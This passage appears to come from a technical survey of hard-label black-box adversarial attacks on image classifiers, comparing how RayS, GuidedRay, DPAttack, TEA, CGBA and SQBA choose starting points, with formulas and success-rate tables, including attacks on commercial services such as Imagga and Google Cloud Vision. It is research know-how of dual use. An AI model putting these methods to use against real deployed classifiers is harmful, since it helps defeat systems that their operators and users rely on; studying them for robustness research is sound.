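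After choosing a starting point, RayS and GuidedRay refine it in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of the starting point better than most comparisons do. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when GuidedRay's start replaces the all-ones start. Each rate comes from 1,000 images.

| Dataset | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +6.2 | +5.5 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
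| CIFAR-100 | +8.3 | +4.2 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

The better starting point mostly helps the attack succeed with fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, for example, the success rate after 1,000 queries rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. If the runs are independent, differences of up to about 4 points could be due to chance, so the gains are convincing at 500 queries but not at 5,000.

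Yuan and colleagues attribute the lack of gain on ImageNet to untargeted attacks being less restrictive, but the CIFAR attacks were untargeted too. Another possibility is that random signs passed the test less often on ImageNet, so more runs used up their 50 tests and began with all ones anyway. The slightly lower rate at 500 queries would fit this explanation, but the difference is too small to confirm it.

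### Noise shaped like the picture

Random signs change from one pixel to the next, while most patterns in a photograph are broader. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, can build a sign direction from the picture's mix of coarse and fine patterns without submitting a query.

The method first separates the picture into a brightness channel and two colour channels, then cuts each into square blocks of $w$ by $w$ pixels. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, as JPEG compression does with blocks of 8 by 8. For a block with values $b_{pq}$, the transform gives the coefficients

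$$B_{ij} = a_i a_j \sum_{p=0}^{w-1}\sum_{q=0}^{w-1} b_{pq}\, \cos\frac{(2p+1)\,i\pi}{2w}\, \cos\frac{(2q+1)\,j\pi}{2w}$$

where $a_0 = \sqrt{1/w}$ and the other $a_i$ are $\sqrt{2/w}$. Each coefficient says how strongly the block contains one pattern of waves. $B_{00}$ is proportional to the block's average, and larger $i$ and $j$ stand for finer stripes and checks. The transform loses nothing, so its inverse rebuilds the block exactly.

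A 224 by 224 picture has 784 blocks of this size, with 64 coefficients per block in each channel. For each channel $c$ and frequency $(i,j)$, the method computes the standard deviation $\sigma_{c,i,j}$ of that coefficient across all the blocks. It then adds random noise to every coefficient, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation. Coarse patterns usually vary more from block to block than fine ones, so they get more noise. Finally the method reverses the transform and keeps the sign of the change at each pixel:

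$$d_n = \mathrm{sign}(x'_n - x)$$

Here $x'_n$ is the noisy picture, and zeros count as $+1$. The result has patches of equal sign. With blocks of 4, 8 and 16 pixels, the roughly 150,000 entries form about 20,000, 11,000 and 6,000 runs of equal sign, while random signs would form about 75,000.

#### Why the picture's frequencies might help

The argument for this weighting is based on a test with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers added noise at one frequency at a time and measured how much the loss rose on models they had full access to. Both this sensitivity and the variation in clean pictures generally fell from coarse patterns to fine ones. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the correlation between the two was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the colour channels.

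The correlation was much less consistent elsewhere. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness. For a network trained to resist adversarial examples, it was 0.70 for brightness but negative for both colours. Brightness matters most, because all the models were more sensitive to it than to colour. The picture's statistics are therefore almost no help in predicting which brightness frequencies ResNet-50 is sensitive to.

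An attacker who knew which frequency the model was most sensitive to could use only that frequency. In the paper's test, this raised the success rate on ResNet-50 by 8.5 points at 50 queries and 5 points at 500, but using a frequency chosen for the wrong model lowered the success rate on the vision transformer by 21 points. Since a black-box attacker doesn't know the architecture, relying on the picture's statistics is safer.

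#### What the theorem assumes

The paper also has a theorem about how well $d_n$ agrees with the gradient. Let $u$ be the vector of signs of the loss gradient. The theorem states that

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle d_n, u\rangle\big] \;\geq\; \gamma - \varepsilon_{\text{sur}} > 0, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin \rho_i$$

The left-hand side is the expected cosine between the two sign vectors, which would be zero if the signs were random. The proof replaces the gradient with a Gaussian stand-in whose strength at each frequency comes from the sensitivity test. $\rho_i$ is the correlation at pixel value $i$ between this stand-in and the noise before taking signs. The arcsine formula converts that correlation into expected agreement between signs, and $\varepsilon_{\text{sur}}$ allows for the difference between the stand-in and the real gradient.

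The proof's weakness is its assumption about $\rho_i$, that the noise and the stand-in are positively correlated on average. The method gives no reason for them to be. The picture's statistics can indicate which frequencies should get strong noise, but not whether a particular coefficient should go up or down. The attack draws the noise without knowing the gradient, so every pattern is as likely as its negative. Their cosines with $u$ cancel, so the expected cosine is zero, as it is for random signs.

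The weighting can still help by making large cosines, both positive and negative, more common. Suppose the noise is confined to the block averages, which are one coefficient in 64 and contain a quarter of the gradient's squared length. Before signs are taken, the typical size of the cosine is then $\sqrt{64}\times\sqrt{1/4} = 4$ times as large as for unweighted noise. About half the directions still point away from the nearest boundary, though they may reach a different wrong label. The rest reach the nearest boundary at about a quarter of the distance needed with unweighted noise.

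The paper plots the measured cosine between each start it compares and the true gradient sign, and $d_n$ has the highest. A wider spread could produce that ranking if the researchers kept only directions that reached the boundary. Choosing the best of several draws could also produce it.

#### How far away the starts are

The measured distances are clearer. On ResNet-50, the researchers compared the median distance for their start with those for the older starts and for two patterned directions that don't use the picture's frequencies. One pattern consists of alternating runs of $+1$ and $-1$, and the other takes its signs from a grid of randomly coloured squares.

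| Start | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.341 | 46.7 |
| Uniform noise | 0.318 | 48.6 |
| Picture from another class | 0.364 | 54.2 |
| All ones, as in RayS | 0.533 | 150.1 |
| All ones, as in ADBA | 0.339 | 121.2 |
| Coloured squares | 0.083 | 32.1 |
| Alternating runs | 0.072 | 27.2 |
| The picture's frequencies | 0.069 | 26.1 |

The frequency start is nearly five times closer than Gaussian noise by ℓ∞ distance, but less than twice as close by ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ column exaggerates the gain because a few very large values set the noise's ℓ∞ distance, while a sign direction changes every pixel equally. The ℓ2 gain is still a substantial head start. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, on other ImageNet pictures, the Boundary Attack began with blended noise and was still at a median distance of 32.0 after 5,000 queries.

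Alternating runs don't depend on the picture, yet they do almost as well, with a median ℓ∞ distance only 4% larger. The averages differ more, at 0.108 for alternating runs and 0.078 for the frequency start, so the frequency start seems to help mainly by avoiding some very poor directions. The small difference in medians and the near-zero brightness correlation on the same network suggest that much of the gain comes from having patches of equal sign rather than from matching the picture's frequencies.

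The two all-ones rows should agree, since the paper describes RayS and ADBA as starting in the same direction. They don't, so they are best treated as a range. In both rows, the all-ones start has a much larger ℓ2 distance than the other starts.

DPAttack builds the frequency direction without queries, but it needs them to choose a block size, because the best size varies from model to model. It makes one direction for each size and tests them all at the same strength. If any of them change the label, it drops the ones that didn't and tries about half the strength. If none do, it tries a greater strength. The search takes about 15 queries per picture on ordinary models and 25 on models trained to resist attacks. Because it compares several directions, it should also favour those that happen to point towards a boundary.

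### Separating the start from the search

Results at very small query budgets best reflect the quality of the starting point, because the attack has had little time to refine it. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on ResNet-50, DPAttack with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of pictures within 10 queries, compared with 2% for RayS and 0% for ADBA. At 50 queries, the rates were 51.5%, 16.5% and 22.5%. The fixed block size was the one with the highest average success rate, so DPAttack's figures here are slightly inflated. The version that chooses a block size for each picture had no successes within 10 queries, because it was still choosing, but reached 55% at 50.

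The pattern was similar on Imagga, a commercial image-labelling service, at the same limit. Successful attacks took a median of 61 queries with ADBA and 6 with the fixed-size version, and six queries allow almost no refinement.

The search matters more in longer runs. ADBA flips the signs in halves of the direction, then quarters, and so on, while DPAttack flips groups of signs that follow the patches already in its start. When DPAttack kept its own start but used ADBA's search on the vision transformer, its success rate fell by no more than 2.5 points at any budget up to 100 queries, but by 11 points at 300.

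They also combined both searches with each start, using 500 queries. The table gives success rates in percent for the vision transformer and a network trained to resist attacks. "Nearer of two" is DPAttack's full start, which measures the distance to the boundary along the frequency direction and along a smoothed version of the coloured squares, then takes the direction with the shorter distance.

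| Start | Transformer, ADBA's search | Transformer, DPAttack's search | Resistant network, ADBA's search | Resistant network, DPAttack's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5 | 70.5 | 16.5 | 42.0 |
| Uniform noise | 62.5 | 72.0 | 18.0 | 43.5 |
| Picture from another class | 76.5 | 76.0 | 36.5 | 43.0 |
| All ones | 75.5 | 75.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Alternating runs | 63.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 44.0 |
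| Coloured squares | 75.5 | 81.5 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| The picture's frequencies | 75.5 | 85.5 | 28.5 | 47.0 |
| Nearer of two | 77.0 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

With ADBA's search, the frequency start does no better than all ones on the transformer and is 16.5 points worse on the resistant network. With DPAttack's search, it beats all ones by 10 points on the transformer and 2 on the resistant network. The rates come from 200 pictures, so the 2-point lead could easily be chance, but the 16.5-point deficit is too large to be chance.

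The 10-point lead depends on both the start and the search. The all-ones start has no patches, so DPAttack's search reduces to ADBA's from there and the two give identical results. The frequency start does better than all ones only when the search uses its patches.

The all-ones start works well despite its distance, probably because nearby pixels tend to have gradients of the same sign, so ADBA's search can improve a large area with one flip. If the search starts from noise, each half or quarter already has a mix of right and wrong signs, and flipping the whole block corrects some but makes others wrong.

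This seems to conflict with the gains Yuan and colleagues found for random signs, since Ray Search also flips whole blocks. But they tested each direction at a fixed distance before accepting it, and their gains were on the much smaller CIFAR images. On ImageNet, their random signs did no better than all ones.

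## Starting points when one chosen label is required

An attacker who needs one particular label can rarely get it from random noise. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, call this almost impossible and start instead from an arbitrary image that the model already assigns to the target class, as Brendel and colleagues did with their dalmatian image. Checking such an image takes one query, but the image usually looks nothing like the original.

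### An image of the target class

A binary search between the reference image and the original reduces the distance, but a lot remains. On ImageNet, *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) used about 20 queries for this search and still ended at an ℓ2 distance of about 85 from the original, equivalent to changing each pixel value by roughly 56 on the 0–255 scale.

Refinement from there is slow. Chen and colleagues gave every targeted attack the same randomly chosen reference image and recorded these median ℓ2 distances on an ImageNet network:

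| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Opt, targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |

HopSkipJumpAttack needed 20,000 queries in a targeted attack to get about as close to the original image as it did with 1,000 in an untargeted one. Part of the gap comes from the stricter goal, and part probably comes from the bad local minima that Chen and his co-authors suspected.

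The shape of the boundary makes such minima more likely. Reza and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. The untargeted slices were nearly flat, while the targeted ones curved sharply around a narrow adversarial region. Ten slices is a very small sample, but Liu and colleagues also decided they couldn't treat the boundary as flat when the two images are far apart. The flat-boundary calculations used so far are therefore unreliable around a distant reference image.

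### A substitute score built from labels

Ilyas and colleagues also start their label-only attack from a reference image. They then replace the missing score with a measure of how reliably the image keeps the target label when small amounts of noise are added.

Suppose the service returns a ranked list of $k$ labels. Let $R(x')$ be $k$ minus the rank of the target label, so that a higher value means a better position on the list. The attacker makes $m$ noisy copies of the current image and averages:

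$$\hat{S}(x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x' + \mu\,\delta_i)$$

Each entry of $\delta_i$ is a random number between $-1$ and $1$. Ilyas and his co-authors used $m = 50$ copies and a noise radius of $\mu = 0.001$, about a quarter of the gap between adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image. If the service returns only its top label, $\hat{S}$ is in effect the share of the 50 copies that keep the target label.

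The attacker can treat $\hat{S}$ as a real score and estimate its gradient by computing $\hat{S}$ at 50 randomly displaced points and seeing which displacements raise it. If each point needs 50 labels, one estimate takes 2,500 queries, so the median of 2.7 million queries per image is enough for about 1,080 estimates.

After each estimate, the attack moves the image in the direction that should make the target label more secure, then clips it so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than a set limit. The attack lowers this limit round by round. In the published settings for the version that uses scores, the limit starts at 0.5 and falls in steps of 0.001. If the label-only attack used the same steps, it needed at least 450 rounds and 1.1 million queries to get from 0.5 to 0.05. A large share of its queries would then result from starting so far from the original image.

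The substitute score also works only very close to the boundary. In the flat model, noise with a radius of 0.001 per pixel value moves the image towards or away from the boundary by about 0.0006 on average. If the image is a little further inside the target region, all the noisy copies keep the target label and the estimate is zero. Lowering the limit helps because it keeps pushing the image back towards the boundary.

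Finding a reference image takes little knowledge of the model. Ilyas and his co-authors attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, which doesn't publish its full list of labels, starting from an ordinary photograph of a dog. They altered it until every pixel value was within 0.1 of a photograph of skiers. The result looked like the skiers, but the service still labelled it "dog". Unlike a hard-label attack, this one used the scores the service returned.

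### Keeping only part of the reference image

Much of a reference image may be unnecessary to get the chosen label. A classifier can probably recognise a dalmatian without the lawn behind it, so an attacker could keep the dog and replace the lawn with the corresponding part of the original image.

Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (*Copy and Paste*, 2019) found that copying small patches from other images is enough to start an attack. With starting points chosen by their method, an advanced version of the Boundary Attack needed 81% fewer queries on ImageNet.

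Pasting in a patch keeps the starting point closer to the original picture because only the area under the patch changes. If two pictures differ by about the same amount everywhere, a patch that covers a share $a$ of the picture gives an ℓ2 distance of about $\sqrt{a}$ times the full distance. A patch covering a quarter of the picture halves the distance, and one covering a tenth reduces it by about two thirds. The attacker must query the model to find out whether a given patch produces the target label.

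Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, keep the edges of the reference image instead. Their method, TEA, relies on evidence that the early layers of image networks respond to edges, and that shapes remain informative even without texture. A standard edge filter marks the outlines in the reference image, and blurring turns these into a mask $M$ with values near 1 at the edges and near 0 in smooth areas. Each step then moves the current picture $x'$ towards the original $x$, mostly outside the edges:

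$$x' \leftarrow x' + \alpha\,(1 - M) \odot (x - x')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. When a step loses the target label, TEA switches to small patches. It picks places where the picture still differs a lot from the original and moves them closer to it. The change fades out towards the patch's border to avoid creating new edges. After 25 failures in a row, another attack takes over the refinement.

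Swaminathan and Akgün tested this on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures and four networks. TEA needed an average of 251 queries to remove 60% of the distance between the two pictures. The next fastest method needed 845. This was AHA, which uses the results of past queries to choose its next steps. On ResNet-50, the median distance after 400 queries was 48.8 for TEA, 71.5 for AHA and 88.2 for HopSkipJumpAttack. HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance had fallen by less than 5 since its hundredth query, probably because it spends most of its early queries estimating directions.

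Pasting patches and preserving edges both suit ℓ2 attacks. They reduce the ℓ∞ distance much less, because it depends on the most altered pixel value, and the parts taken from the reference image still differ from the original by as much as before.

Another approach is to blend the two images inside a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The generator can't reproduce the original image exactly, so the attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds the missing detail, $R$, to every picture it generates. Adding $R$ to a generated version of the reference image can make it lose the target label. The attack therefore subtracts $R$ from the reference image before converting it into a latent vector, so that the subtraction and the later addition roughly cancel out.

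Even then the label is sometimes wrong, so the attack corrects the latent vector with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. Computing those gradients requires a model that the attacker can differentiate, which the standard hard-label setting doesn't provide.

### Choosing among several reference images

An attacker with several images of the target class can look for the one that gives the nearest boundary point. Reza and colleagues do this with the same shortcut that saves queries when comparing random directions. They run a binary search towards the first image, then test each further image with one query at the smallest boundary distance found so far. They run a new binary search only if the model returns the target label.

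With one image, this took about 20 queries and reached a distance of about 85. With 50 images, it took about 110 more queries and reduced the distance by more than 30. That number of queries is about what one would expect. Testing each of the 49 later images once takes 49 queries, which leaves about 61 for binary searches. Only an image that beats the best distance so far needs a binary search. When images come in random order, 3.5 of the 49 do so on average, which allows about 17 queries per search.

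Queries spent choosing a starting image save many more later. On ResNet-50, CGBA-H, the version of CGBA designed for targeted attacks, needed about 1,000 queries to reach a median distance of 56.0 when it started from one random image. Choosing the starting image from 50 candidates let it reach about the same distance with 130 queries. The supplement to *CGBA* shows the same advantage on two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Any attack that starts from a boundary point could choose its starting image this way.

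The single test can still miss a good direction where the target region is thin. The need for 50 pictures of the target class is a larger limitation, since these are easy to find for dalmatians but may be harder to find for one particular person's face. TEA needs only one picture, though in its own tests it took between 200 and 300 queries to bring the median below 55. An attacker could also combine the two methods by starting TEA from the best of the 50.

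### Turning a reference image into a sign direction

For ℓ∞ attacks, Yuan and colleagues search only among sign directions. Their reason is that strong white-box attacks often end up with perturbations of this form. A reference image $\tilde{x}$ suggests one such direction:

$$d = \mathrm{sign}(\tilde{x} - x)$$

The direction $d$ indicates only whether each pixel value is higher or lower in the reference image than in $x$, not by how much. Moving along $d$ changes a patch of sky that is almost the same in both images as much as it changes the dog in front of it. The reference image therefore doesn't normally lie on the ray from $x$ along $d$, and the ray may never reach the target class.

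To see how often it does, the researchers took 5,000 correctly classified pictures from each dataset and assigned each picture a random target class. They built one direction from an image of the target class and another from an image of some other class. Then they checked 200 points along each ray, clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The first two columns of figures below give the share of rays that reached the target class. The last three give the share of 1,000 attacks that found a usable direction within 10,000 queries.

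| Dataset | Ray from another class | Ray from target class | RayS | GuidedRay, 1 reference | GuidedRay, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% | 41.6% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% | 13.5% | 41.2% | 61.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.52% | 10.12% | 0% | 42.0% | 75.1% |

A target-class image helps most on ImageNet, where it raises the rate almost twentyfold. Because the targets were random, the 0.52% figure also means that a ray passes through only about five of the 999 wrong classes on average. An attacker who ignores the target class when choosing a direction therefore depends on the target being one of those five.

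#### Why the directions need to differ

If one direction fails, the attacker can try another, but a very similar one will probably fail too. An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested this by comparing the signs produced by many variations of a reference image. Among the variations that changed the fewest signs (3% on average), 38% of directions reached the target class, compared with only 40% among those that changed the most (43% on average).

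The difference appeared in sets of 200 directions, where at least one direction worked in 73% of trials if the directions were similar and in 98% if they were varied. If the similar directions had succeeded or failed independently, all 200 would almost never have failed together. About three independent tries would be expected to reach 73%, and about eight to reach 98%. Some pictures are harder to attack than others, which makes both sets look more repetitive than they are.

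RayS flips blocks of signs in the all-ones direction, so its early directions closely resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, 42% of its runs found a usable direction, and the average query count implies that these took about 20 queries each. The other runs used their full budget of 10,000 queries without finding one.

#### The search for a direction

GuidedRay searches for a targeted direction much as it does for an untargeted one, but it alters a reference image instead of the original. For each attempt, it picks a reference image and randomly adds Gaussian noise, rotates the image by any angle, crops and enlarges it, or changes its colours. It then applies the same one-query test to the resulting sign direction, at the altered image's ℓ2 distance from the original, and accepts the direction only if the model returns the target label.

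This test changes each pixel value by

$$r = \frac{\|\tilde{x}^* - x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\tilde{x}^*$ is the altered reference image. The test may reject a direction that would have worked at another radius. In exchange, each failure uses only one query, while scanning a whole ray as in the experiment above would use 200. Of the four alterations, changing the colours worked best by itself on all three datasets. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless mix all four by default, which gave the best results on ImageNet.

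The fallback to the all-ones direction did not affect the targeted results, because the researchers let the search for a direction use the whole query budget before giving up.

With one reference image, the search used an average of 6,264 queries on ImageNet, counting each failure as 10,000. The successful runs must have averaged about 1,100, more than double a 500-query budget, although many may have finished quickly while a few very slow ones raised the average.

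#### Results against five other attacks

The table gives success rates in percent after 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, measured on 1,000 pictures per dataset. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.03 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet. Tangent and Bounce are later attacks that, like HopSkipJumpAttack, move along the boundary.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.1 / 0.9 / 3.6 / 8.0 | 0 / 0.2 / 0.7 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 1.8 / 3.7 / 6.1 |
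| HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.5 / 8.7 / 31.8 / 51.8 | 0.4 / 1.4 / 6.5 / 16.6 | 15.0 / 18.3 / 25.5 / 35.5 |
| Tangent | 1.6 / 9.1 / 31.8 / 51.0 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 6.8 / 15.5 | 14.7 / 16.7 / 27.1 / 33.3 |
| Bounce | 3.7 / 10.8 / 41.5 / 69.5 | 0.4 / 1.8 / 11.5 / 26.1 | 12.8 / 15.6 / 22.7 / 29.0 |
| RayS | 5.2 / 14.1 / 32.3 / 38.9 | 0 / 0.6 / 2.1 / 3.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GuidedRay | 14.4 / 31.3 / 69.5 / 81.0 | 2.3 / 5.3 / 21.6 / 30.4 | 17.1 / 24.6 / 35.6 / 40.2 |

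GuidedRay has the highest success rate in every comparison. Its lead is largest on CIFAR-10, where its success rate is nearly three times that of the next-best attack at 500 queries and more than twice as high at 1,000. On ImageNet, its 2.1-point lead over HopSkipJumpAttack at 500 queries could be due to chance, but its leads at 1,000 and 3,000 queries are too large for that.

RayS was the only attack in this comparison without a reference image, which put it at a disadvantage. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tested a version that starts from the sign direction of the same reference image. On CIFAR-100, this version did only slightly better than ordinary RayS and much worse than GuidedRay. One direction based on the target class isn't enough, which is consistent with the finding that 11.9% of such rays reach the target on that dataset.

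More reference images help GuidedRay most on ImageNet, where its success rate after 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one image to 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with thirty. On CIFAR-10, using ten images instead of one raised the rate after 5,000 queries from 81.0% to 91.1% but made almost no difference after 500. The other attacks in these experiments had only one reference image, and none used the selection method of Reza and colleagues.

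### How much of the difficulty comes from using signs

Finding a first sign direction can be a serious bottleneck. On ImageNet, GuidedRay with one reference image found no usable direction in 58% of runs, even after 10,000 queries. Yet in each of those runs the attacker already had an image with the target label, and HopSkipJumpAttack could have started from it immediately.

HopSkipJumpAttack can do this even when it minimises the ℓ∞ distance. It limits the change to each pixel value to some amount $c$, giving the picture

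$$x_c = x + \mathrm{clip}(\tilde{x} - x,\, -c,\, c)$$

and looks for the smallest $c$ that keeps the target label. At $c = 1$ the picture is the reference image itself, so the search always has somewhere to start. As $c$ falls, more and more pixel values reach the limit, and the perturbation comes to resemble $c$ times the sign direction. The smaller differences between the two pictures stay small, though, while a sign direction enlarges them to match the rest.

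Using signs still has a clear benefit. GuidedRay beat HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet even though most of its runs never got started, so the runs that did start must have succeeded very often. GuidedRay could be improved by abandoning sign directions after a few hundred failures and continuing from the reference image. This fallback would be more useful than the all-ones direction, which never led RayS to the target class on ImageNet.

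#### A generous limit on ImageNet

The size of the permitted change also affects how important the starting point seems. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 lets every pixel value change by up to 51 on a 255-step scale, which is easy to see. It allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 78, more than HopSkipJumpAttack's median ℓ2 distance of 72 after 1,000 targeted queries. Yuan and colleagues used a smaller limit of 0.03 in their untargeted ImageNet tests, and Ilyas and colleagues used 0.05 for targeted attacks in 2018. In targeted tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.091 with 20,000 queries.

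With such a loose limit, a run that finds a direction has almost finished. For example, if the reference image is at an ℓ2 distance of 100 from the original, the one-query test changes each pixel value by 0.26, and that change has to shrink by only 0.06 for an accepted direction to count as a success. The results are consistent with this. GuidedRay found a direction for 42.0% of ImageNet pictures within 10,000 queries and met the limit for 40.2% within 5,000. With ten reference images, the figures were 75.1% and 71.4%.

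The starting point matters less on CIFAR-10, where the limit is much tighter. GuidedRay found a direction in 90.6% of runs, and the successful searches averaged about 390 queries, but only 14.4% of attacks met the limit within 500 queries. Most of the remaining work was refinement. The ImageNet results are therefore strong evidence that finding a sign direction is hard, but weaker evidence about how often this would be the main obstacle if the final picture had to look like the original.

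#### An acceptance rate that doesn't fit

One reported result is hard to reconcile with the others. Yuan and colleagues also applied the one-query test to 5,000 pairs of pictures from each dataset, using unaltered reference images, and report that it accepted 42.7% of directions on CIFAR-10, 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 47.2% on ImageNet.

This test queries a point on the same ray that the earlier experiment scanned at 200 points. Those points were so close together that one of them would have differed from the tested picture by at most one step out of 255, so almost any direction that passes the test should also have counted as reaching the target class in the scan. Yet the test's acceptance rate is higher than the scan's rate on all three datasets. On ImageNet, it is 47.2%, compared with 10.12% for the scan.

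The 47.2% acceptance rate for ImageNet also conflicts with how often GuidedRay found directions. If a single test passed that often, up to 10,000 tests on altered versions of the reference image should have succeeded in far more than 42.0% of runs. With ten reference images, at least one of ten independent tests would pass 99.8% of the time, but GuidedRay succeeded only 75.1% of the time. A pass rate of 10.12% fits much better, since at least one of ten independent tests would then pass about 66% of the time.

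Clipping might explain some of the discrepancy, because the formula for the scan limits pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and the formula for the one-query test doesn't. If the acceptance experiment left out clipping, some accepted pictures may have had pixel values that no ordinary image file can store. The pictures or target classes may also have differed. Until someone repeats the measurement, 10.12% is the safer estimate for ImageNet. That figure comes from checking 200 points on each ray, so the chance of passing at a single point is probably lower.

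## Starting points taken from surrogate models and earlier attacks

An attacker who has a classifier similar to the one under attack can compute a starting direction instead of guessing it. This works because a perturbation that fools one model often fools another, which is called transfer. Li and colleagues note that transfer happens even between networks with very different structures, as long as their training data are similar. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), the models also have to do the same task.

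### Three ways to use a surrogate

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to attack it, then use the resulting example against the attacked model without further changes. In the setting of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker builds the example without querying the attacked model. If the example makes several surrogates predict a chosen target label, the attacked model is more likely to predict that label too, and *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* cites one such ensemble attack that had high success against Clarifai's commercial service. But Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, point out that a pure transfer attack cannot adjust when the surrogate's gradient leads to an example that the attacked model still labels correctly.

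A perturbation that fails as a finished attack can still be a good starting point. In the flat CIFAR-10 example, a surrogate direction with a cosine of 0.1 reaches the boundary at a distance of 2.0, so the transfer fails under an ℓ2 limit of 1. But 2.0 is much closer than the 3.4 an attacker can expect from the best of 1,000 random directions. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) hypothesizes more generally that examples computed on a local model lie closer to the region the attacker wants than the original image does, even if they don't fully transfer.

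The attacker can also use the surrogate during refinement, computing its gradient at each step to help choose the search direction. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, adds that the attacker can use the labels the target returns to retrain the surrogate or to set the weights of several surrogates.

### Perturbations found for other images

Earlier attacks on the same model can also supply starting directions. Mathur's thesis, *Initializing Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Using Known Perturbations*, replaces Sign-OPT's random starting directions with perturbations already found for other images.

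In the abstract, Mathur reports a "significant drop" in initial distance on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but gives no figures and makes no claim about the final distance. The drop is plausible because random directions are easy to improve on. In the flat example, a known perturbation does better than the best of 100 random directions if its cosine similarity with the direction of the shortest path to the boundary is above about 0.046. A smaller initial distance doesn't guarantee a smaller final one, since refinement may close the gap.

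The known perturbations also took queries to find. The method therefore doesn't help an attacker with only one image, but an attacker with thousands can spread those queries across them. How to choose which old perturbation to try on a new image is still an open question, and Mathur suggests similar vulnerability between images as a topic for future research.

*NATTACK* (2019), a score-based attack, extends the idea by training a network to predict where the attack should start on a new image. The network learns from pairs of original and adversarial images, produced by running the attack on a benchmark's training images.

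### SQBA: a surrogate start for small budgets

The Small-Query Black-Box Attack (SQBA), by Park and his co-authors, builds its starting point from the signs of the surrogate's loss gradient at the original image, as the fast gradient sign method does. A binary search then moves this point towards the original image until it reaches the attacked model's boundary.

For each round of refinement, SQBA computes the surrogate's gradient at several points on the line from the original image to one that fools the surrogate. Near the original, these gradients run parallel to the line. From about a fifth of the way along, they are nearly at right angles to it. SQBA uses only gradients from that part of the line, because they are more useful to an attack that has to move along the boundary. It tries a short step along each and keeps the one that preserves the wrong label and ends nearest to the original.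 A line search and another binary search complete the round.

Once the line search returns a step of 1 or less, SQBA switches to HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate, which averages the labels of random steps around the current point. In round $t$, SQBA takes about $10\sqrt{t+1}$ such steps, fewer than HopSkipJumpAttack uses.

Park and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was at most a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm. This limit is loose. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it allows a typical change of about 13 of the 255 steps. The table gives success rates in percent after 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 queries, measured on 1,000 images per network. SQBA's rates are for the better of two surrogates.

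| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, ImageNet | EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.5 / 10.5 / 11.4 / 32.1 | 11.4 / 13.6 / 14.4 / 15.7 | 5.5 / 7.5 / 7.2 / 7.3 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.2 / 9.7 / 33.2 / 60.5 | 2.2 / 10.2 / 24.0 / 40.8 | 1.7 / 5.2 / 12.0 / 24.6 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 3.0 / 5.5 / 13.7 / 30.3 | 6.3 / 9.0 / 22.7 / 40.6 | 2.0 / 3.4 / 7.5 / 21.6 |
| SQBA | 38.4 / 52.1 / 66.1 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 69.2 / 73.3 / 80.9 | 33.8 / 38.2 / 46.8 / 55.2 |

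Most of SQBA's successes come early. On VGG-16, its success rate reached 65.5% within 100 queries and rose only 15 points over the next 900, while HopSkipJumpAttack's rose 39.

The Biased Boundary Attack also uses a surrogate, but only to guide its steps, and Park and his co-authors started it from random noise. On VGG-16, with the same ResNet-18 surrogate as SQBA, it reached 6.3% after 100 queries. The two attacks also refine differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, but it suggests that SQBA's early lead comes largely from its start.

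### Prior-OPT: measuring how good the hint is

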